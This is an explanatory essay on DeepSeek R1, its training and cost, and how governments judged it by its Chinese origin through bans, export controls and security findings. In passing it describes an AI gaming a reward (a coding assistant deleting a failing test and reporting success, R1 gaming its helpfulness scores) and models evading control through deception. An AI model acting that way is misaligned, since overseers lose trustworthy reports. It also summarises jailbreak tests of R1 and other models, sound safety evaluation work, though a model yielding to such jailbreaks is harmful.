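# DeepSeek R1 and the judging of AI models by national origin

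## Judging a model by what it does and by who made it

DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025 and let anyone download it. It performed nearly as well as the best American models of the day. Over the next two years, US authorities banned DeepSeek from government devices, a House committee reported on the company, and federal evaluators scored its models partly on agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. In 2026 an order removed DeepSeek from civilian agencies. In most of these actions, officials treated the model's country of origin as a risk in itself.

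A government agency or other buyer can judge a model by testing it or by looking at who made it. Testers might ask the model for help with a nerve agent, have it try to break into a practice network, or hide a malicious instruction in a web page to see whether it obeys. Looking at the maker means finding out where the company is based and which government can give it orders. The two methods can lead to different conclusions, since a model that does well on every test can come from a firm that a hostile state can command, and one from a trusted domestic firm can give weapons advice when a request is cleverly worded. Origin-based risk is the risk people attribute to a model because of the country or government its maker answers to, regardless of how the model performs on tests.

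### Capabilities, safeguards and weights

Capability risk comes from what a model can help someone do. A model that guides an untrained person through making a toxin poses this risk, even though it is doing what its user asked. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend, as when a coding assistant told to fix a failing test deletes the test and reports success. Safeguards are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, such as a request to write ransomware. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past those trained refusals. Capability and safeguards are separate properties, though they are easily confused. A weak model with no safeguards may do little harm because it can't help much, and a strong model with good safeguards becomes dangerous once somebody finds the right jailbreak.

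*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's weights as the parameters that represent the strength of the connections in its neural network. Training adjusts the weights, and they do much to determine what the model outputs. R1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights and run it. People can therefore use it in two ways. Someone who types a question into DeepSeek's own app is a hosted user. The question goes to DeepSeek's servers, and DeepSeek can keep it or change the model at any time. A hospital that runs a downloaded copy of R1 on its own isolated machines is a self-hosted user. DeepSeek receives nothing from the hospital and cannot alter its copy.

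Open weights are a reason to worry less about who made a model and more about what it can do. When users host a model themselves, the maker is cut off from them, which removes the most obvious reason to care who the maker is. But the maker also can't watch for abuse or stop it. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), highlights the 2026 safety report's point that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace.

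### How governments described the risk in 2023 and 2024

In November 2023 Britain hosted 27 other countries and the European Union at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. They agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), which located the danger in highly capable general-purpose models and attributed it to deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It identified cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. The chair's statement, also from the UK Government, added the prospect of sudden leaps in capability. China and the United States both joined the declaration, which treated many of these risks as international by nature. It let countries classify risks according to "national circumstances", so it did not rule out a harder line on particular suppliers.

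Two days before the summit opened, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Its central category was the "dual-use foundation model", which it defined as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gave three examples: such a model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws across a wide range of targets, or evade human control through deception, which is close to what researchers mean by misalignment. The definition depended on what a model was capable of, so a model met it even if its maker had added safeguards.

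Companies developing these models had to tell the government their training plans, who owned and held the weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming (organised attempts to find a system's flaws). Until officials set better criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Red-team reports in this early period had to cover biological weapons, software exploits, attempts to influence real events and the possibility that a model might copy itself.

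The order did take nationality into account when it directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Even there, the reporting requirement depended on whether a model could be used in cyberattacks, again with 10²⁶ operations as the provisional threshold. The order's opening section also states that "AI reflects the principles of the people who build it". Later critics of DeepSeek could have cited that sentence in support of their view, but the order's definition of a dangerous model does not include that idea. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) applied the definition to open models, it added only the condition that the developer had released the weights to the public.

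Britain and the United States founded the first AI safety institutes around the time of the summit to test frontier models for such dangers. The American institute belonged to the Commerce Department, which renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI later evaluated DeepSeek's models.

President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the month R1 appeared, but the focus on capability continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds similar tasks in Executive Order 14409 of 2026, which has its own category of "covered frontier models". The report by Bengio and colleagues sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories, none of which refers to a model's country of origin: malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic effects such as those on jobs.

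### Judging technology by its supplier

American officials had meanwhile developed a separate way of judging technology, most clearly seen in the case of Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. The Department of Homeland Security banned Kaspersky's products from federal networks in 2017, as the law firm Sidley recounts in *U.S. Commerce Department Issues First-of-Its-Kind Determination Banning Certain Software Products and Services*. In June 2024 the Commerce Department extended the ban to customers throughout the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) relies on an executive order covering technology from any person owned, controlled or subject to direction by a "foreign adversary", or under its jurisdiction. According to Sidley, the legal list of foreign adversaries then included China together with Hong Kong, Cuba, Iran, North Korea,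 Russia and the Maduro government in Venezuela.

The bureau gave three grounds. First, Kaspersky is subject to Russian jurisdiction and must comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service, which the company did not dispute. Second, its software has access to sensitive data on customers' machines. Third, that access would let Moscow plant malware or withhold protective updates from chosen victims. The bureau considered how well the product caught viruses irrelevant, since the risk lay in how Russia might use it. It rejected Kaspersky's offers to reduce that risk because engineers in Russia would keep their access despite new staff and procedures in the American branch, and the company's leaders could rewrite its internal data rules at will. The published reasoning is based on what Russia could do rather than on a proven attack, and the bureau put its detailed replies to the company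 in a confidential appendix.

The case for the ban rested on the software's access as well as the company's origin. Antivirus software works at the kernel level, the core of the operating system, from which a program can reach everything on the device. Two of the three grounds for the ban depended on that access. The ban also exempted Kaspersky's training courses and threat-intelligence products where these were purely informational. These came from the same Russian company but gave it no access to users' computers.

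Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, met a similar objection. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying its equipment, out of concern that Beijing could use the company to spy on or disrupt the networks it supplied. The *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress had adopted the year before, seemed to confirm the worry. The China analyst Murray Scot Tanner translates its two main provisions in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017). Article 7 obliges "any organization or citizen" to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law, and Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand that help. The law does not define "intelligence" or explicitly grant a right to refuse. Under Article 28, people who obstruct intelligence work face up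 to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime.

The law does set limits on paper. Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law and respect human rights, and Article 27 lets anyone report officials who exceed their powers. The drafters also removed "enterprises" from the list of those who must assist, so a company's duty now depends on the looser word "organization". Tanner was unsure how much relief this would bring. Companies might be able to complain only to the agencies themselves, and the law sets out no procedure for halting an improper demand. Washington also compels companies to help, but American companies have sued over its secret requests for data, so the two countries differ more in how companies can resist than in whether they can be compelled. The statute is good evidence that Beijing can ask a Chinese AI company for assistance and expect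 to get it, but not that it has done so.

In *TikTok Inc. et al. v. Garland, Attorney General* (2025), the US Supreme Court considered how far a mere possibility of this kind can justify a ban. TikTok, the video app, had challenged a 2024 act of Congress that made it unlawful to distribute or maintain the app in the United States unless its Chinese-controlled parent, ByteDance, gave it up. TikTok argued that Beijing was unlikely to demand its users' data because it had better ways to get such information. The Court replied that Congress may act on a forecast. It held that, even if China had not yet used its hold over ByteDance to reach American users' data, the government's view that it might do so was a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. Changing what people saw on the app would not exempt TikTok from the act, but a change of owner would, provided the sale also cut its ties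 to ByteDance over data and the recommendation algorithm.

The justices stressed that their ruling was narrow. It depended on TikTok's scale and on the personal data of 170 million American users, and a law against any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. The government had also argued that Beijing might covertly alter what the app showed people. The appeals court had accepted that argument, but the US Supreme Court found the concern about data sufficient and left the question of manipulation unresolved. This leaves a considerable gap in the precedent for chatbots, because their critics worry about slanted answers as well as data collection.

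Judging a product by its supplier requires no test of the product, because the feared harm would come later. Inspecting an antivirus program today can't reveal what an update ordered by the FSB might do next month. A lawyer can use company records and statutes to establish who owns the supplier and which governments have jurisdiction over it, and therefore who could order such an update. Congress gave officials another supplier-based tool in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which lets them exclude suppliers from federal systems. They used it against DeepSeek in 2026.

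One drawback of this reasoning is that good engineering and years of good behaviour do little to clear a supplier of suspicion. The reasoning is also weaker when the maker has less continuing access to the product. It applies to DeepSeek's hosted app, which, like TikTok, sends user data to a company under Chinese jurisdiction. A downloaded copy of R1 on an isolated machine sends no data back and receives no updates unless the user installs them. Anything the maker could use to do harm through that copy must already be in the weights, where a test might find it, though perhaps not easily.

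### Securitization

Political scientists call the process by which an issue becomes a security threat "securitization". Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker, usually someone with authority, declares that something valuable is in danger. If an audience accepts the claim, exceptional measures that ordinary politics would not have allowed become possible. Buzan and Wæver later wrote, in a passage quoted by Stritzel (2007), that the community comes to treat something "as an existential threat to a valued referent object", where "referent object" means the thing in danger. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* reports that the 1998 book compares the declaration to placing a bet or naming a ship, since saying the words is itself the act. Another E-International Relations article stresses that the declaration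 can fail because the audience decides whether to accept it. The audience's decision doesn't settle whether the danger is real, since even a true warning has to persuade people. TikTok's history fits the pattern fairly well. In August 2020 Trump declared Chinese-owned apps a threat to national security and ordered a ban on dealings with ByteDance, but federal courts blocked it because the president had exceeded his powers. Four years later Congress accepted much the same claim and wrote the ban into law, with broad support from both parties.

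## The release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and the first reactions

DeepSeek, a start-up based in Hangzhou, released R1 on January 20, 2025. Its release notice described the model as "on par with OpenAI-o1", then the best reasoning model from the American company OpenAI (DeepSeek, 2025). Anyone could use R1 free on DeepSeek's website. DeepSeek also published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use, alter and sell them with almost no conditions. It released six smaller models alongside R1, made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. By September people had downloaded R1 from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face 10.9 million times, more than any other open-weight model there, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

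### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek described its method in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In September 2025 the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started from V3 Base, a model DeepSeek had trained to predict text. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the attempts that score highly more likely.

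DeepSeek's researchers chose problems in mathematics, coding and logic because a computer can check the answers, either by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running a program against test cases. The model also received a reward for separating its reasoning from its answer. At this stage the researchers gave it no worked examples of good reasoning. They also did not use a second neural network to score the answers, because a model in training tends to find and exploit the scoring network's mistakes.

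The scoring method is called group relative policy optimization. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Other terms in the formula keep each update small and the model close to an earlier copy of itself. An older method, proximal policy optimization, usually needs another model of similar size to predict rewards, so DeepSeek's method saved memory and computing time.

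The first result was an experimental model called R1-Zero. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers grew longer, and it began checking its own steps and trying other approaches. Its answers were also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

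To make R1 itself, the team went back to V3 Base and first trained it on a few thousand readable examples. They then applied reinforcement learning that also rewarded keeping to one language, trained the model on a broader set of examples that included ordinary writing, and finished with more reinforcement learning. In that last phase, they scored responses for helpfulness and safety only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led the model to game the scores. The safety scores came from a separate model that the team had trained on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. R1's training in refusing harmful requests therefore came late and was fairly brief.

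The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* compares R1 with the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 against 79.2% for o1, and the two were also close in competitive programming. R1 trailed o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and by much more on a test of obscure facts (30.1% to 47.0%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. On the 2025 AIME, released after R1's training, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 80%, so memorised answers can't explain most of R1's performance. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a charge the House China committee later took up.

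### What the $5.6 million covered

News reports often gave the cost of R1 as about $5.6 million or $6 million. That figure is the cost of training V3, from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which DeepSeek had published the month before. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips, nearly all of it for the main training run, and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. The report states that this total excludes earlier research and trial runs. The total also excludes salaries and the price of buying chips. R1 required another 147,000 chip-hours, worth $294,000 at the same rate, not counting preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

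The figure is believable as a measure of one training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from V3's size and training data that the run should have needed about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. V3 also took less computing time than some American models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips to reach similar or worse performance, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

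The cost claimed for DeepSeek's model is a poor measure of what it takes to develop such a model. Analysts at Bank of America called the claim "misleading" because it left out research and experiments, PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an American open model, makes a similar point about the whole industry. It reports how long the work took instead of giving only a dollar figure, because a headline cost hides the many runs developers need to find settings that work.

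Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, gave the fullest account of the cost in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published on January 29. He accepted the $6 million figure but rejected the comparison with the billions that American companies were spending, because it compared one training run with whole research budgets. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He also cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion, which would put its total spending not far from that of American laboratories.

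Amodei also argued that V3 was no cheaper than expected from the trend. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was behind the best American models by a further factor of two. On those assumptions, it would be normal for a Chinese model to cost an eighth as much as a year-old American one. If the American model had cost $45 million, the expected cost would be about $5.6 million. Both factors are his own rough estimates, and he had a commercial interest in playing down a competitor. But his argument doesn't depend on DeepSeek having lied. He did consider it new that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected saving.

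### The last week of January

V3 had caused little stir outside the field. R1 was easier to notice, partly because its app was free and showed users the model's reasoning, which OpenAI kept hidden. R1 was also cheap for businesses. VentureBeat put its price at $2.19 per million output tokens (pieces of words), compared with $60 for o1. By Monday, January 27, DeepSeek's assistant had passed ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store, according to StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption*.

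On that Monday Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company on Wall Street and more than twice the previous record, also Nvidia's. The Nasdaq fell 3.1%. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) gives a slightly lower figure and reports that Nvidia's shares fell 16.86%. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that the sell-off cost about $1 trillion across the US market. Investors feared that good models might need fewer chips and that the industry had therefore been spending too much on them. Nvidia praised R1 as an "excellent AI advancement". Amodei found the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling because, in his experience, companies respond to cheaper training by building bigger models for the same money.

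Trump spoke to House Republicans in Miami that evening. He told them that R1 "should be a wake-up call for our industries" and that Americans needed to be "laser-focused on competing to win". He also said that cheaper AI could be "very much a positive development", according to The Hill's *Trump: DeepSeek 'wake-up call' for US tech giants*. The headline of Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025) suggests that House Speaker Mike Johnson took a harsher line at the same event.

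Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, agreed that the race would be competitive. Sacks added that R1 showed Trump had been right to rescind Biden's executive order, which Sacks believed had held back American companies while China had no such rules. The administration was thus using R1 early on to argue against testing and reporting requirements at home. In the terms of securitization theory, Trump, the speaker with the most authority, had described a business rival and had not yet called the model a security threat.

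### The Sputnik comparison

The day before the crash, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had written on X that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. The launch alarmed Americans because they had assumed that they led in technology, and because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to their cities. Within a year, Congress had created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which funded teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages, and the Pentagon had set up the research agency now called DARPA. The alarm also led politicians to warn of a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour, although the United States was ahead.

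Andreessen's one-line post gave no argument, but there is a reasonable case for it. R1 came from a country that many Americans had thought was well behind, and officials quickly began to talk about national effort. Even Amodei, who was trying to calm the panic, called it "geopolitically significant" that a Chinese firm had reached this point on the cost curve first.

The Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite in 1957, whereas DeepSeek, by Amodei's account, had essentially replicated OpenAI's o1, which was already on sale. Sputnik was also a state project that grew out of a secret missile programme, while DeepSeek was a private company that published its method and released the model for free. An American would probably not have praised Sputnik the way Andreessen praised R1, which he called "a profound gift to the world" two days before comparing it to Sputnik.

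Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to the idea of a national contest. He wrote that the release showed open models overtaking proprietary ones, and that people who thought China was overtaking the United States had misread it. DeepSeek had built on research that others had published, and others could now build on DeepSeek's. This reading suited Meta, the best-known American publisher of open-weight models. American laboratories could adopt DeepSeek's published methods at once, but that doesn't show that the two countries had stopped competing. The American government was already trying to limit China's supply of chips.

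### The argument over export controls

The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the original rules by slowing the links between chips, but Washington banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023. DeepSeek's success in training V3 on H800s led some observers to conclude that the policy had failed. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* makes the milder claim that such controls cannot completely stop a targeted country from building models near the frontier. It also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, whose complaint suggests that the controls did constrain the company. He had said that money was never its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

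In his essay, Amodei mainly defended the export controls on chips. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. He argued that smugglers might hide a trade worth $1 billion but not one worth $100 billion, so the controls could still keep China from getting that many. If the controls failed, China might put more of its AI into military use and take "a commanding lead on the global stage", whereas effective controls might give the United States and its allies a lasting advantage.

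The argument depends heavily on timing. In an early February interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, Amodei agreed that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years. Controls that delay them by a few years matter much more if those years are decisive. The goal is also open to objection. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summed up his position as a preference for living under all-powerful AI that is American-owned rather than Chinese-owned, and the essay offers little comfort to readers who distrust both.

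Amodei partly answered this in the interview by connecting the controls to safety. He said that if the two countries were level, neither would dare to slow down, but that a two-year American lead might let developers spend six months of it making their systems safe. He conceded that the plan might be futile. The plan also depends on American companies using the time that way, and Sacks had just cited R1 as a reason to require less of them.

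Amodei's concern about origin was therefore about the Chinese government, rather than about R1 harming the Americans who used it. He wrote that DeepSeek's staff were not adversaries and seemed to be curious researchers, but that they were "beholden to an authoritarian government" which would be more dangerous with AI equal to America's. That danger would remain if R1 were banned from American phones, and restricting chip sales would not protect an American who typed private information into DeepSeek's app. His argument depended little on whether the weights were open, which in the interview he called mostly a red herring.

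### The first safety tests

On January 31 the American networking company Cisco published a test of R1's safeguards, run with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. They drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation, and used an automated method to turn them into jailbreaks. R1 complied with all 50. The same attack succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview, 36% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64% against Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 86% against GPT-4o.

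Cisco's attack also succeeded 96% of the time against Llama 3.1 405B, an American model with open weights. Llama and R1 differed by only two answers out of 50. The result is good evidence that R1's safeguards were weak, but it doesn't separate American models from the Chinese one. The gap between o1-preview and GPT-4o, both from OpenAI, was far larger than the gap between the worst American model and R1. The test measured only whether a model complied, and a compliant answer may be useless to a criminal.

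DeepSeek also found R1 vulnerable to jailbreaks in its own tests, which it published with the Nature paper. Its researchers wrote 1,120 risky questions in Chinese and English, combined them with jailbreak texts from a set of 2,232, and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. Without the jailbreaks, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time, not much worse than GPT-4o's 22.0%. With them, R1's rate rose to 85.9%, while GPT-4o's was 30.4% and o1's 12.1%. Guo and colleagues nevertheless rated R1's built-in safety as "moderate" and comparable with GPT-4o's, which is fair for plain questions but not for jailbreaks.

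The comparison is a little unfair to R1, because the American models' results included whatever outside filters their companies had added. DeepSeek's own service also has a filter, in which a keyword list flags suspicious conversations and V3 then checks them against written standards to decide whether to withdraw the reply. With this filter on, the unsafe rate under jailbreaks fell to 4.3%, though the system also rejected 87.3% of the requests. People who download R1 do not get this filter, and DeepSeek advised them to build their own.

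DeepSeek's servers were therefore the safer place to run R1 for a buyer worried about misuse, but the worse place for one worried about the Chinese government. The filter's standards, reproduced in the paper's supplement, forbid help with weapons and hacking, but they also require answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations" and forbid teaching people how to get around network restrictions. Users had already found in January that the app would not discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

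In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei described a different kind of test, in which Anthropic checks whether models will produce information about biological weapons that people cannot easily find through Google or in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did worse than "basically any model we'd ever tested" and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He gave no scores or sample questions and did not explain how the testers had phrased their requests, so outsiders could not check the finding or compare it with Cisco's. He did not think the models of the day were "literally dangerous in this way", but said they might be later that year or the next.

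These early tests are now mainly of historical interest, although CAISI's evaluations from September 2025 onwards also found DeepSeek's models easier to jailbreak than the American ones it chose for comparison. Amodei wanted DeepSeek to respond to the bioweapons result by taking such risks seriously, and he said he would be happy to see it copy Anthropic's safety methods. That would not have changed his mind about chips. He told ChinaTalk that he objected to China's form of government and that his view would be "completely different" if the country had liberalised, although the model would still have had no blocks on bioweapons information in that case.

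## Bans on government devices in 2025

Governments began restricting DeepSeek within days of R1's release. Most wanted to keep civil servants from typing confidential information into a Chinese company's app, a more ordinary worry than Amodei's fear of a militarily dominant China. The bans generally applied to government phones and computers and left private citizens free to use DeepSeek.

### Who banned what

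American federal bodies were among the first to act. In late January 2025 the US Navy warned its personnel against using DeepSeek, citing security and ethical concerns that included the model's origin. The warning also reminded them of existing guidance against using open-source generative AI for official work, according to *DeepSeek* (2025), a review by the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit. The chief administrative officer of the House of Representatives declared DeepSeek unauthorised on House devices while staff reviewed it, and warned that attackers were already exploiting it to deliver malicious software. The Pentagon blocked DeepSeek's website only after some employees had used it for several days.

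Texas followed on January 31, when Governor Greg Abbott added six apps to the state's list of prohibited technologies (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps*, 2025). DeepSeek was the only AI chatbot among them. The others were the social media apps RedNote and Lemon8 and the share-trading apps Webull, Tiger Brokers and Moomoo. State employees and contractors could no longer use them on state devices or on personal devices they used for work. Abbott said he would not let the Chinese Communist Party "infiltrate our state's critical infrastructure" through apps that harvest data. He had told state agencies to divest from China two months earlier, so the DeepSeek ban was part of an existing campaign. StateScoop reported that Texas was the first state to block these apps and compared the order to the TikTok bans many states adopted in 2022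 and 2023.

New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state devices in February. The table gives the main cases in date order.

| Authority | Date in 2025 | Scope | Main stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy | Late January | DeepSeek, for Navy personnel | Security and ethics, including the model's origin |
| Italy | January 30 | DeepSeek's service throughout the country | European data-protection law |
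| NASA | By January 31 | DeepSeek, within the agency | Privacy and national security |
| Texas | January 31 | Six Chinese-linked apps on work devices | Data harvesting by the Chinese Communist Party |
| Taiwan | By February 3 | DeepSeek, in government agencies | National security |
| Australia | February 4 | DeepSeek's products, apps and web services on government systems | National security |
| South Korea | Early February | DeepSeek, on computers at the foreign, trade and defence ministries | Data collection and possible leaks |
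| New York | February 10 | DeepSeek's app on state devices and networks | Foreign surveillance and censorship |
| Virginia | February 11 | DeepSeek's app on state devices and networks | Chinese access to data |
| Berlin, Germany | June 27 | Complaint asking Apple and Google to review the app | European data-protection law |
| Czech Republic | July 9 | DeepSeek's products in public administration | Chinese state access to data |

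Of these, only Texas named a class of Chinese products. The rest singled out DeepSeek, though Taiwan already restricted Chinese technology in government offices. Some American legislators wanted to go further. A Kansas bill listed in LegiPlex's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* covered DeepSeek and any other AI platform "controlled by a country of concern". The bill also dealt with genetic sequencers made in a foreign adversary country, which are related to chatbots only by national origin.

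### Data-protection law and Chinese jurisdiction

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, acted under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. It had asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data, and the companies behind DeepSeek answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this reply "completely insufficient". The same reply would have caused trouble for a company from any country. In 2023 the Garante had stopped OpenAI from offering ChatGPT in Italy for about a month, until OpenAI changed how it informed users about their data.

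EU law requires a company that sends personal data out of the EU to ensure that the data stays protected to a comparable standard. Berlin's data-protection commissioner argued that DeepSeek had not shown this for data it sent to China, and reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, leaving the two companies to decide whether to remove it. The report was not a ban, although newspapers sometimes counted Germany among the countries that had banned DeepSeek.

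A company can often fix a breach of data-protection law, and South Korea offers the clearest example. The country's privacy regulator had DeepSeek suspend new downloads in February, then allowed them again in April after the company revised its privacy policy. Three ministries separately blocked DeepSeek on their own computers over related concerns about data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

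DeepSeek had no such remedy in Texas or Virginia. Abbott objected to the Chinese Communist Party, and a better privacy policy would not have put DeepSeek out of the party's reach. The Commerce Department had reasoned the same way about Kaspersky, and the argument was easy to apply to DeepSeek because the company disclosed in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China. The ban also caused little disruption, since employees could use other chatbots.

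The Center for Internet Security extends the argument from the app to the model. Citing China's intelligence laws, it argues that integrating DeepSeek "or other Chinese-made GenAI models" very probably creates security risks. But it describes access to data held by Chinese companies, so a danger from a self-hosted copy would need a different explanation.

Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, described the government's approach as country-agnostic and based on the risk to government systems. That may be a fair description of the procedure, which could be used against any supplier. But a large part of the risk from DeepSeek's app was that a foreign government could demand the data, and that risk is hard to assess without considering which government it is.

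### What security researchers found

Two of the three technical findings about DeepSeek that are often discussed with the bans came too late to explain the earliest bans. The security company Wiz announced the first finding on January 29. Reports of the second, by the security firm Feroot, appeared on February 5, and the mobile-security firm NowSecure (2025) published the third on February 6. By then the Navy, NASA, Texas, Italy, Taiwan and Australia had all acted. NowSecure mentioned the "swift bans" in its introduction.

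Wiz researchers had examined the public parts of DeepSeek's network and within minutes found a database that required no password. One table held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. Anyone could run any query from a web browser and, depending on the database's configuration, might also have been able to copy passwords and files from the server. The researchers listed the tables and stopped there. DeepSeek closed the database within half an hour of hearing from them.

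This was a serious lapse and a good reason for government employees with confidential work to avoid DeepSeek's service. Any competent stranger could have read what users typed, whether or not Beijing ever asked for it, though the lapse did not show that anyone had. A careless company in any country could have made the same mistake, and Wiz concluded that, across the industry, the immediate dangers of AI applications come from the infrastructure around them.

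Feroot's researchers decoded deliberately obscured code on DeepSeek's web login page and found links to China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company that American regulators had barred from the US market in 2019. Feroot concluded that creating an account or logging in "may involve" China Mobile. Tau (2025), in *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile*, reported for the Associated Press (AP) that the code could send some login information to the company. A second group of experts confirmed the link for the AP, but one of them saw no data going to China Mobile in his tests. He thought the connection was probably active for some users or login methods.

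Some later accounts went beyond this evidence. The Center for Internet Security called the code an "intentionally hidden backdoor", although it also reported that the expert had not observed a transfer. A backdoor normally means a secret way into a system, whereas Feroot had found code that might send login details out. GZERO Media's *First US DeepSeek ban could be on the horizon* attributed the China Mobile link to DeepSeek's privacy policy, which would mean the company had admitted it. The code may have had an innocent purpose, since websites often ask a telephone company to confirm a user's number. Nobody established that this was the purpose, and the fact that the code was obscured did not help DeepSeek's case.

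NowSecure tested DeepSeek's iPhone app on real devices and monitored its traffic. The app had disabled an Apple protection that stops apps from sending sensitive data without encryption, and it sent some registration and device details unencrypted. Someone on the same network could read or change them in transit. The app also used Triple DES, an outdated encryption method, with the key written into the program, so anyone who took the program apart could recover the key. The researchers also found a username and password in a cache on the phone, which a thief could read in certain conditions, such as when the phone was unlocked.

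The unencrypted material included the phone's language settings, model and operating system. It apparently did not include users' conversations, because the chat addresses in NowSecure's list of the app's connections all use encryption. The firm was more concerned that someone could combine small details to identify people. In its example, two users ask the same harmless question about nanoparticles. One seems to be a student, while the other has a new iPad on FirstNet, the American network for emergency services, and would look like a valuable target to a spy.

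The app also sent performance and tracking data to Volcengine, a cloud service owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent. At least one Volcengine address led to a server in the United States, but NowSecure pointed out that a company in China can still read data stored on a server elsewhere. NowSecure also acknowledged that many apps collect similar data.

*Experts Flag Security, Privacy Risks in DeepSeek A.I. App for iOS*, on the technology blog Pixel Envy, observed that NowSecure's most pressing concerns had little to do with the app's country of origin. That seems right about the missing encryption, but less so about the data sent to ByteDance. In a statement reprinted in AppleInsider's *DeepSeek's iOS app sends unencrypted data to Chinese servers*, NowSecure co-founder Andrew Hoog said DeepSeek had neglected basic practices "either intentionally or unintentionally". The University of Waterloo's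 *DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses* (2025) reports that the university's own technicians confirmed the lack of encryption in transit, so that finding does not rest on NowSecure alone.

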